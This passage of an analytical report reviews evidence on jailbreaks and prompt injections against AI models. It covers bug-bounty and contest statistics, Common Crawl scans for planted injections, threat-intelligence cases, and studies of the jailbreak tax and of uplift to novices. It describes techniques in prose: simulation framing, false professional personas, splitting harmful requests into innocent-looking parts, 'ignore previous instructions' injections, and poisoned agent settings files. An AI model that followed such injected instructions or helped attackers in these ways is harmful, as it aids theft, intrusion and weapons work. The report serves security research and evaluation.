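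For each model, total successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. A constant success rate would produce this pattern, but so would a few people finding good attacks and reusing them repeatedly. One participant wrote 63 versions of an attack, telling the model it was inside a simulation and giving it a fake control panel. With small changes, the attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

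Attacks developed against a difficult target can also work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus, and these attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, never worked on Opus.

Gray Swan has continued the series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that companies run around their models. Attacks on this software should be better evidence about deployed products than attacks on simulated tools.

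### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they have found one in every system they tested. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the Institute gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

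Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the improvement doesn't extend to every kind of request a model might refuse. Davies contrasts about 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He attributes better safeguards to companies' engineering work, not to more intelligent models. Scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

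The experts always succeeded, so their times can be reported without the bound needed for a bounty with no successes. But the times depend on who the experts are. They presumably count from when the experts start on a new model and exclude the years spent learning their methods. An equally skilled criminal could do seven hours of work in a day, but a beginner might need months or might never succeed. Developers have started to use expert hours in safety cases, which a later section covers.

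### Contestants and criminals

Like the competitors in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people in these programmes had permission to attack. Anthropic notes that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off its filters, and update the filters when it found a weakness. It left the filters unchanged during the public demo. Participants in the demo also learned from its grader at once whether an answer was good enough, while somebody trying to make a chemical weapon might have to follow the instructions to find out.

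A contestant gets paid for a high score even if the answer is useless. In the first bounty, many of the best reports exploited the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others made the model write so much that parts of the reply matched the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was weaker than the filters.

Only about 16% of a sample of bounty prompts succeeded when replayed on a model with no safety training, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions. Most of these prompts would therefore have failed even without a defence, so the filters don't account for every failed attempt.

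Unlike contestants, criminals can keep trying after a contest closes and can choose what to ask. In the first bounty, the hardest question received a passing answer in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. An attacker who needs only the easy answer does not need a universal jailbreak.

The prizes may also be too small to attract the best attackers. The first bounty paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Each of Gray Swan's 2025 contests had a prize fund of about $86 per participant. A few winners earned much more, but someone with a reliable jailbreak might prefer to sell it or keep it secret.

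Whether a contest exaggerates the danger depends on the attacker. It probably exaggerates the danger from a scammer who would lose his account after an hour, but it may understate the danger from a government team with six months and no interest in prizes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is closer to real conditions, because it invites attacks on deployed systems and also tests whether Anthropic's monitoring detects them.

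### What people add to automated search

People can notice scoring errors or faults in the surrounding software, as participants in the first bounty did. Anthropic's later testing found an attack that split a harmful request among a program's functions and asked the model to reassemble it. An automated search could use this method only if its designer included it or the attacking model generated it.

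Automated and human testing can give different impressions of the same defence. Shortly before the public demo, Anthropic ran 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts against an updated version of its filters. The success rate was 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them, and no single technique got answers to all ten test questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the filters also protected against universal jailbreaks. Within days, a participant in the demo had found one. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the demo used different questions and possibly different filters, but the automated results had given little reason to expect a universal jailbreak. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people likewise succeeded in scenarios where the search program failed.

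Experts using automated tools can also find jailbreaks that a bounty misses. Anthropic's bounty drew 569,000 attempts but yielded no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, a lightweight filter backed by a stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

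## What attackers have been observed doing

Unlike contestants, criminals don't agree to have their attempts recorded, so evidence about them has to come from text they leave on web pages, servers they leave unsecured, investigations of break-ins, and AI companies' logs.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued from case studies that people trying to fool machine learning systems mostly use simple tactics, regardless of what researchers publish. Real cases were hard to find at the time, and a 2023 review found that many attacks described as "real-world" were researchers' demonstrations. Since then, two teams have searched the public web for prompt injections, and AI companies have begun regularly reporting on the attackers they catch.

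### Two searches of the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Its researchers first looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so Google's language model, Gemini, then judged whether each suspicious passage fitted the document around it, and people checked the results.

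Many of the genuine injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries or get assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, including one who lured them to a second page that never stops loading. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or delete files. Google's example of attempted data theft was a site author's experiment, and Google thought the file-deleting commands were unlikely to work. It did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as those using data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025.

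Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. The post gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't state whether the comparison adjusts for snapshot size.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and their colleagues (2026) counted injections across 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 snapshot. They searched for 3,963 phrases and reviewed all 27,860 matches, many of them in groups, to separate working instructions from text about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

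The paper's total of 15,387 injections is higher because it includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers queried both for the same kinds of phrases, so these cases can't show how common injections are. They account for most of the 2,042 hosts in the combined data. The table covers all 15,387 injections, some of which have more than one purpose.

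| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Fewer than one in a thousand injections were attempts to steal data. Site operators placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and about 1% were in comments and similar contributions.

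Khodayari and Acharya class the first row as offensive, but some of it may be self-defence. It consists mostly of instructions to produce rubbish, and the most common wording tells an AI to return random numbers. The main targets are crawlers and scrapers, which copy web pages in bulk, and a site owner who resents them might well want to spoil the copies. The scraper's operator could still call this an attack, though it is very different from stealing somebody's emails.

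The injections also come from fewer people than their number suggests. Just 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. One template, which sends the reader to another website, occurs 1,262 times on a single host. Another, which tells an AI to return a fixed text indefinitely, occurs on 1,018 hosts, half the hosts in the data. On 1,017 hosts, injections appear in X-LLM, a hidden field that servers send along with a page. These and the fixed-text injections are probably mostly the same cases, and they could all come from one operator or one widely copied configuration file.

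Of the pages affected in October 2025, the researchers found year-old copies of 8,620 in the Internet Archive, and about two thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

Khodayari and Acharya tested 100 different injections by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate, 8%, was for small models that received the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows a passage is hidden. Closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials.

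These rates are far below those that search-based attacks reached in the laboratory, but some attacks failed for reasons other than the models' resistance. When models received the server's complete response, a quarter of the trials ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long. The models also had no tools, so the experiment could not test whether an agent that accepted an instruction would have acted on it.

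### Attacks that a phrase search would miss

Both teams searched for known phrases, which limited what they could find, so their results don't establish that people who attack AI systems are unsophisticated. Khodayari and Acharya report that in 99% of the injections they found, the attacker tells the model to abandon its current task. But many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions", so the search was bound to turn up mostly injections of this type. Searching for known phrases may also partly explain the small number of templates.

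Skilled attackers have good reason to avoid these phrases, since simple filters also look for them. A program that rewrites its attack until it gets past a filter may end up with wording that neither team would have recognised. The two teams' searches were therefore best at finding the attacks that are easiest to block.

Khodayari and Acharya describe their count as a lower bound. It leaves out injections inside images and may miss those in other languages or in disguised wording. A malicious site can also show an injection only to AI agents, in which case Common Crawl saves the harmless version. They cite a report in which the security company Palo Alto Networks describes disguised injections and injections generated as the page loads.

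Neither team searched private email or shared documents, and Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, including most social media. Someone who wants one company's data has little reason to put the attack on a public page.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint thought templates shared between websites suggested "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". But people acting independently could also have copied the templates from one another, and neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

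The near absence of published data-theft prompts in Google's results is more informative. A search for known wording should be good at finding copies of published attacks if its list of phrases covers them, so if many criminals had been pasting those prompts into public web pages, Google would probably have found them. The two searches are therefore decent evidence that few people were placing recognisable data-theft attacks on the open web up to early 2026.

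These observations don't show why. Attackers may have lacked the skill, or they may have seen no profit in it. Google favours the second explanation, noting that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had compromised them. It expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated, because agents are now more capable and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs.

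### How attackers get past refusals

Jailbreaks leave few traces on the web, but the company that runs the model logs every conversation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic search these logs for misuse and publish some of what they find. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and state-backed spies, also draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

Google's *AI risk and resilience* reports that in early 2025, groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran used Gemini to fix code and study software flaws, but largely failed to get around its safeguards. By November, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), some attackers from Iran and allegedly from China had found that it helped to pose as students, researchers or participants in hacking contests when seeking restricted information.

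Attackers can also hide the purpose of a request by dividing it up. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models had refused openly malicious requests from Russian-speaking criminals, who then asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code that they could assemble themselves. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported the following month, the attackers both told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and split the operation into small tasks that each seemed innocent.

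Attackers were still using false stories in 2026. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that told Gemini to act as an expert on router security. The group said it had extracted the files from a device and was auditing them for flaws that would let an outsider run code without logging in. The report calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking". PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, contained a prompt that gave the model a harmless role before asking it to work out where to tap on the victim's screen.

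None of these methods needs a search program, partly because the requests can look legitimate. A professional who audits routers might type the same words as the spy. The request is harmful because of who sent it, and the model has no good way to check that. Tests built on openly harmful requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, measure a different weakness, so their attack success rates are a poor guide to how often a false professional identity works. The companies' reports don't give that rate either, because they describe selected cases and omit the number of failed attempts.

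The May report adds that in early 2026 attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against the central safeguards of the most advanced models. They often attacked the software around the models instead. Some published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. A criminal group called TeamPCP inserted a program for stealing passwords and access keys into several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models.

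In a later and even simpler case, a suspected North Korean group altered a settings file for the coding assistant Claude Code, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. When a developer started the assistant, it automatically downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives the attackers access to the computer. The attackers did not need to get an instruction past the model's safeguards.

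Changing a file is the easier option for an attacker who has already broken into a company's network. These cases support Gilmer and colleagues' advice to ask what else an attacker could do to reach the same goal. They don't show that the safeguards would withstand attackers who had no such alternative.

### Buying more attempts

Anyone who tries to jailbreak a commercial chatbot risks losing their account, which should limit how often they try. The May report suggests that organised groups have found ways around this. One Chinese-linked group tried to use a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, and is supposed to pass the CAPTCHA and text-message checks. Another used software that combines many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into one service, so several people can share the cost.

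Pooling accounts also makes misuse harder to detect. If 50 accounts each send two suspicious requests a day, none of them looks as suspicious as a single account that sends a hundred. The provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together, for instance by noticing that they share network equipment. A laboratory test that allows hundreds of attempts may be realistic for such groups, though it is still a poor model of someone with one account and a few spare hours.

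Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), which covers Google's September report, quotes the company's view that the price of premium models and computing power is one of the main barriers for attackers. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* describes incidents in which criminals avoided paying by breaking into a company's cloud account and using its allowance of AI services. The fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and in the worst they reached $1 million before the victim stopped them. The cost of the searches described earlier would matter little to an attacker with this kind of access.

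### Cases of greater skill

A *zero-day* exploit in Google's May report is the clearest counterexample to the view that attackers are clumsy. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Criminals planning a mass attack had a script that bypassed the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular program for managing servers. They still needed a valid password to use it. The flaw was a logic error in which the program's developer had written an exception to the check into the code. Standard tools for finding flaws mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss errors like this.

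Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that an AI model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its published evidence is mostly the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

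In other cases, attackers were more persistent than inventive. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Some attackers practised with AI agents on deliberately vulnerable systems before using the results on real ones. Others experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability reports, formatted as an add-on for Claude, to help the model look for flaws as an experienced auditor would. These attackers behaved much more like an optimised attacker than like someone who pastes in a prompt and gives up.

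By the middle of the year, agents were doing more of the attackers' work. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign from there. The campaign collected thousands of other organisations' passwords and keys in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they came up, and changed network addresses without help. Even so, Google wrote in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

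Two months later it had found something close to one. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that a framework called exploit_agent is the first case Google has identified in which attackers fully automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. NTN24 describes how it works:

1. Compare the code of popular web applications before and after each security update.
2. Work out from the differences what flaw the update fixed.
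3. Write an exploit for that flaw.
4. Run the exploit automatically.

The targets appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. Google found the framework on an exposed test server that also held data stolen from victims, so some break-ins had succeeded. The published accounts don't make clear how many of these the automated steps achieved without human help. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguishes such cases from attacks that are autonomous at every stage.

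In these examples, AI is a tool for breaking into ordinary software. They show that some attackers can run automated searches, read the results and improve their methods, but not that anyone has used those skills to defeat an AI model's safeguards.

### Detection bias

Reports by AI companies cover only the attackers the companies detect, and some attackers are much easier to detect than others. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a chatbot, 800 clumsily and 200 skilfully. If the company catches half of the clumsy attackers and 5% of the skilful ones, it will catch 400 clumsy attackers and 10 skilful ones. Skilful attackers then make up about 2% of those caught, although they are 20% of all the attackers.

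The same arithmetic can produce a false trend. If the company gets better at detection and catches 20% of the skilful attackers the following year, it will have 40 such cases, or 9% of the total. A reader could easily conclude that attackers had become more skilful when only detection had improved.

Several of Google's findings depended on attackers' mistakes. Attackers left two servers exposed to the internet, one containing exploit_agent and another used to manage more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Whoever wrote the zero-day script could easily have deleted the telltale comments. NTN24 reports that current attack frameworks prioritise speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces, so investigators are more likely to find them than a careful attacker working by hand.

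Companies also see mainly what happens on their own systems. Google doesn't believe the criminals behind the zero-day used Gemini, so its Gemini logs would not have revealed them, and it learned of the exploit by other means. An attacker who runs an open model on her own computer leaves no conversation log with any provider. Because exploit_agent used both commercial and local models, even a provider that examined its logs closely might have seen only part of the operation.

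If a spy convincingly claims to be a security researcher, the conversation looks like legitimate work and the company may never examine it. Reports therefore include only the false stories that somebody saw through, perhaps often because the company already knew the group from its other activities. This would make well-known state-backed groups look more prominent, and unknown criminals less prominent, than they really are.

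Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a zero-day makes a better report than another request for a phishing email, so the published cases lean towards greater sophistication. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it announced a new security product in response to the findings of its November report. The individual cases are still good evidence that particular methods are in use, but they are poor evidence of how common those methods are.

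### Better tools for opportunists

In early 2025, Google described attackers who mostly used AI as an assistant. By late 2026, it had recovered working systems that scan targets, write exploits and run them. Better detection may explain part of this change, but it would be hard to explain all of it that way, because these systems exist however many attackers use them.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Hindustan Times that for the most part attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. AI suits this work because a security update shows an attacker where to look for the flaw, whereas finding a zero-day requires a much wider search.

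According to NTN24, the number of newly disclosed flaws and exploits almost doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. These figures include the work of people who didn't use AI, and one month's jump may not last. Published exploits also may not work. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared, many probably written by AI. Defenders had to check them while also looking for real attacks.

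Many of the new tools are available to anyone. Google has seen attackers using or trying out CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, three open-source frameworks written for legitimate security testing. One attacker used a system based on PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October 2026. Attackers can also buy ready-made access to AI from services such as Xanthorox, part of what Google calls an "underground jailbreak ecosystem". Customers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model themselves.

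Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, describes the effect as one of reach, which does not imply equal skill. A beginner with PentAGI can scan as many organisations as a government team, but may still be unable to tell which results matter, stay hidden once inside, or make money from what he steals.

The distinction between opportunistic and optimised attackers is becoming less useful for predicting their methods. An attacker can now choose targets casually, yet use a program that keeps trying to break into each one until it succeeds or has no more methods to try. If this spreads to attacks on AI systems, developers will have less reason to dismiss search-based tests as unrealistic.

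None of the published cases described here involves an attacker who ran a search like GPT-Red's against a model's safeguards. False stories and altered settings files may have worked well enough without one. But some groups already have most of what such a search requires: pooled accounts, open models, and agents that adjust their methods according to the results.

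## Studies of what a successful attack is worth to an attacker

An attack that the judge records as a success may still leave the attacker far from the money, data or weapon they wanted. How far depends mostly on the kind of harm.

In a *one-step harm*, the model's response itself does the damage. If a planted email makes an assistant send a customer's passport number to a stranger, the stranger needs nothing more from the assistant. A test can check directly whether this happens, as Google's prompt-injection test does, so the attack success rate is close to a measure of the harm itself.

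In a *many-step harm*, the model's response is only one of the things an attacker needs. Someone who gets a model to explain how to produce a virus still has to understand the explanation, obtain materials, do the work and notice when it goes wrong. If only one person in a hundred could manage all that, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time would lead to harm in less than 1% of cases. Lowering the success rate might not help much, because the attacker can easily ask again.

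Many harms fall in between. An unauthorised payment takes more than one step to profit from, because the thief has to get the money out before the bank reverses it. A leaked password is valuable only to someone who can use it.

### Answers that comply but don't help

One early paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. It quoted part of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, most of the answers were vague or incoherent, and the full responses about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

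Their test, StrongREJECT, scores how useful a response is as well as whether the model complied:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A model that answers with nonsense gets 0, the same as one that refuses. Most of the 37 jailbreaks tried on three models, including GPT-4o, scored poorly. However, an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on every model.

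Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks made models less competent and tested this in two experiments. They first sent jailbroken versions of harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model trained to answer such requests without a jailbreak. Because Dolphin was already willing to answer, any difference in its scores between jailbreaks had to come from its competence. They then applied the same jailbreaks to 171 ordinary exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

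For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes the answers easy to grade and safe to publish, but it also means that a jailbreak with a perfect score may give an attacker nothing that a search engine wouldn't.

In newer work, some attacks are still scored as successes even though the responses are useless to an attacker. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translation into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time on three small open models when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. Judge error may explain part of the gap, but many of the responses were useless. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English. When the request was for a letter making false accusations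 to someone's employer, the model returned a garbled version of the request.

### Measuring the jailbreak tax

To measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's competence, a researcher needs questions with known answers and the model's score on them without safeguards. Bomb-making instructions are hard to mark, and companies rarely release models without safeguards. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models treat harmless questions as forbidden. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote school maths problems to involve topics like bombs and drug trafficking, so that the model's safety training made it refuse. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers.

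They define the jailbreak tax as

(B − J) / B

where B is the share of questions that the model gets right without safeguards, and J is the share it gets right when a jailbreak has made it answer.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was among the highest for PAIR, the early method in which one language model refines prompts against another. PAIR cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school maths problems by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Retraining the model to answer again, or filling the prompt with examples of compliance, barely reduced accuracy, so the model still had the ability and the loss came from particular jailbreaks. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a similar method got answers more than 99% of the time, while the jailbreaks tested on that model cut accuracy by up to 26%.

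Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between a jailbreak's success rate and its tax, the share of the model's accuracy lost when the jailbreak works. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put the less useful one first. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right. Attack A makes it answer 99% of the time with a tax of 90%, and attack B makes it answer 50% of the time with no tax. An attacker would get correct answers to about 9% of questions with A and 45% with B.

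Wrong answers can also be hard to spot. In one rewritten problem about drug traffickers' pay, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but made a mistake partway through and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A criminal who couldn't do the calculation himself would have had no obvious reason to doubt the answer.

### The loss on newer models

Jailbreaks still make newer models less accurate, but the loss has become small on the strongest ones tested. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five multiple-choice science tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as it could.

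An attacker cares more about the quality of the answers than about how much quality the jailbreak takes away. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outperformed Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests, so an attacker who can choose between models might get better answers by jailbreaking the stronger one than by using the weaker one without a jailbreak.

In the 2025 study, the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. The choice of jailbreaks may explain why the newer study's results differ. Of its 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. Some of the jailbreaks also came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which paid for detailed answers, so participants had a reason to discard methods that made the answers worse. The two studies used mostly different attacks and different families of models, so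 these explanations remain guesses.

Losses were larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the loss was about 40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors add up over a long chain of reasoning, though they didn't test this.

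Even a small loss of accuracy could greatly reduce an attacker's chance of completing a long project. If a project needs 30 correct answers in a row and the model is normally right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 30 right is 21%, assuming errors are independent. A 7.7% loss of accuracy cuts that chance to about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't recognise a wrong answer. This is more realistic for someone growing cells, who may not discover a mistake for a week, than for a programmer, who can ask again when the code crashes.

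The tests probably understate the losses an attacker would see. For each jailbreak and test, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best, but an attacker without an answer key wouldn't know which was best. A confused model can also get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

However, an attacker can choose the jailbreak that least reduces the model's capability. The strongest automated attack in the study got past Anthropic's filters in nearly every test, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on a substantial loss of capability in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This seems right, because a safety case has to cover even an attacker who picks the best jailbreak.

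### A laboratory trial with beginners

Even a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps beginners with practical biology. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

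Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocol, so they had to work out what to do and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The trial's main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the difference precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

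Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large improvement they had planned for, but weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and typically about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

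The models did well on written biology tests but often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Beginners often don't know enough to notice such errors, though an expert might have. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle the equipment.

The trial gives some idea of how much a perfect jailbreak would have helped these beginners, because the models ran without separate safety filters. The models could still refuse on their own, so participants may have met some refusals, though such harmless tasks should have caused few. Even an attack success rate of 100% against those models' safeguards would probably have given people like these only a modest advantage.

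That conclusion doesn't extend to later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill at using them are all improving. They didn't test experts, who could catch a model's mistakes. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous process. Even if a new trial found a much larger benefit for each task, it might not show whether a beginner could finish such a project alone.

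### Which steps of a cyberattack get cheaper

Computer crime also takes many steps, but its costs are easier to study because investigators have records of real break-ins. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, use those records in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Their framework looks for the steps that make an attack expensive and asks whether AI makes them cheaper. It has four stages:

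1. Choose typical attacks. The team used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other data, to select seven, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the bottlenecks. Incident records and expert estimates show which steps take the most time, money or skill.
3. Test the model on those steps, comparing its speed and reliability with what people or ordinary tools can do.
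4. Combine the results to estimate how much cheaper the whole attack becomes.

In a hypothetical break-in that costs $20,000, the attacker spends $500 on writing convincing emails, $14,000 on finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, and $5,500 on staying hidden and copying the data. A model that writes the emails for free saves her 2.5% of the total, while one that halves the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw saves $7,000, or 35%. If she can keep trying, a jailbreak that works one time in ten on requests for exploits is therefore worth more to her than one that always works on requests for emails.

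Rodriguez and colleagues applied the framework to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6% on those about exploiting flaws. They concluded that models of that time mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That conclusion is now out of date, because by late 2026 Google had found attackers running systems that wrote and used exploits automatically.

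The framework is hard to apply. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of each step is subjective and depends on the circumstances. They also measure solve rates and use them to chart potential savings, but they don't estimate how much money an attacker would save. A model that solves 6% of exploitation challenges could save an attacker almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how quickly she can tell a working exploit from a broken one.

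### Whether attackers would use the help

A model can be good at a task that attackers don't need help with. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment also has to estimate how often attackers would use a capability and how much damage they would do with it. They expect attackers to adopt AI where it saves money, lets them attack more people, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people it enables to attack.

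The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, even though language models can write fluent emails at almost no cost. An industry group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. This suggests that writing the emails was never the main obstacle. Scammers may not even want better emails. Herley has argued that some make their messages obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply.

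This evidence has gaps, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda partly acknowledge. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The number of phishing attacks also doesn't show whether each one became more convincing or earned more money.

In their own test, the researchers asked three models from 2023 and 2024 for help with 100 small technical tasks useful to attackers, such as searching a Linux computer for access keys. The models complied with 90% to 99% of these neutrally worded requests, but with only 8% to 34% of openly malicious hacking requests from HarmBench. Their answers to the neutral requests were correct 33% to 55% of the time. An attacker could therefore get a good deal of help without a jailbreak, much as the spies later did by posing as security researchers.

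Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless rated the risk from this kind of help as moderate. It made known techniques quicker to learn and use, but it did not enable complete beginners to carry out a whole attack, and it made no new kind of attack possible. They judged the risk from their list of factors and did not measure what real attackers gained.

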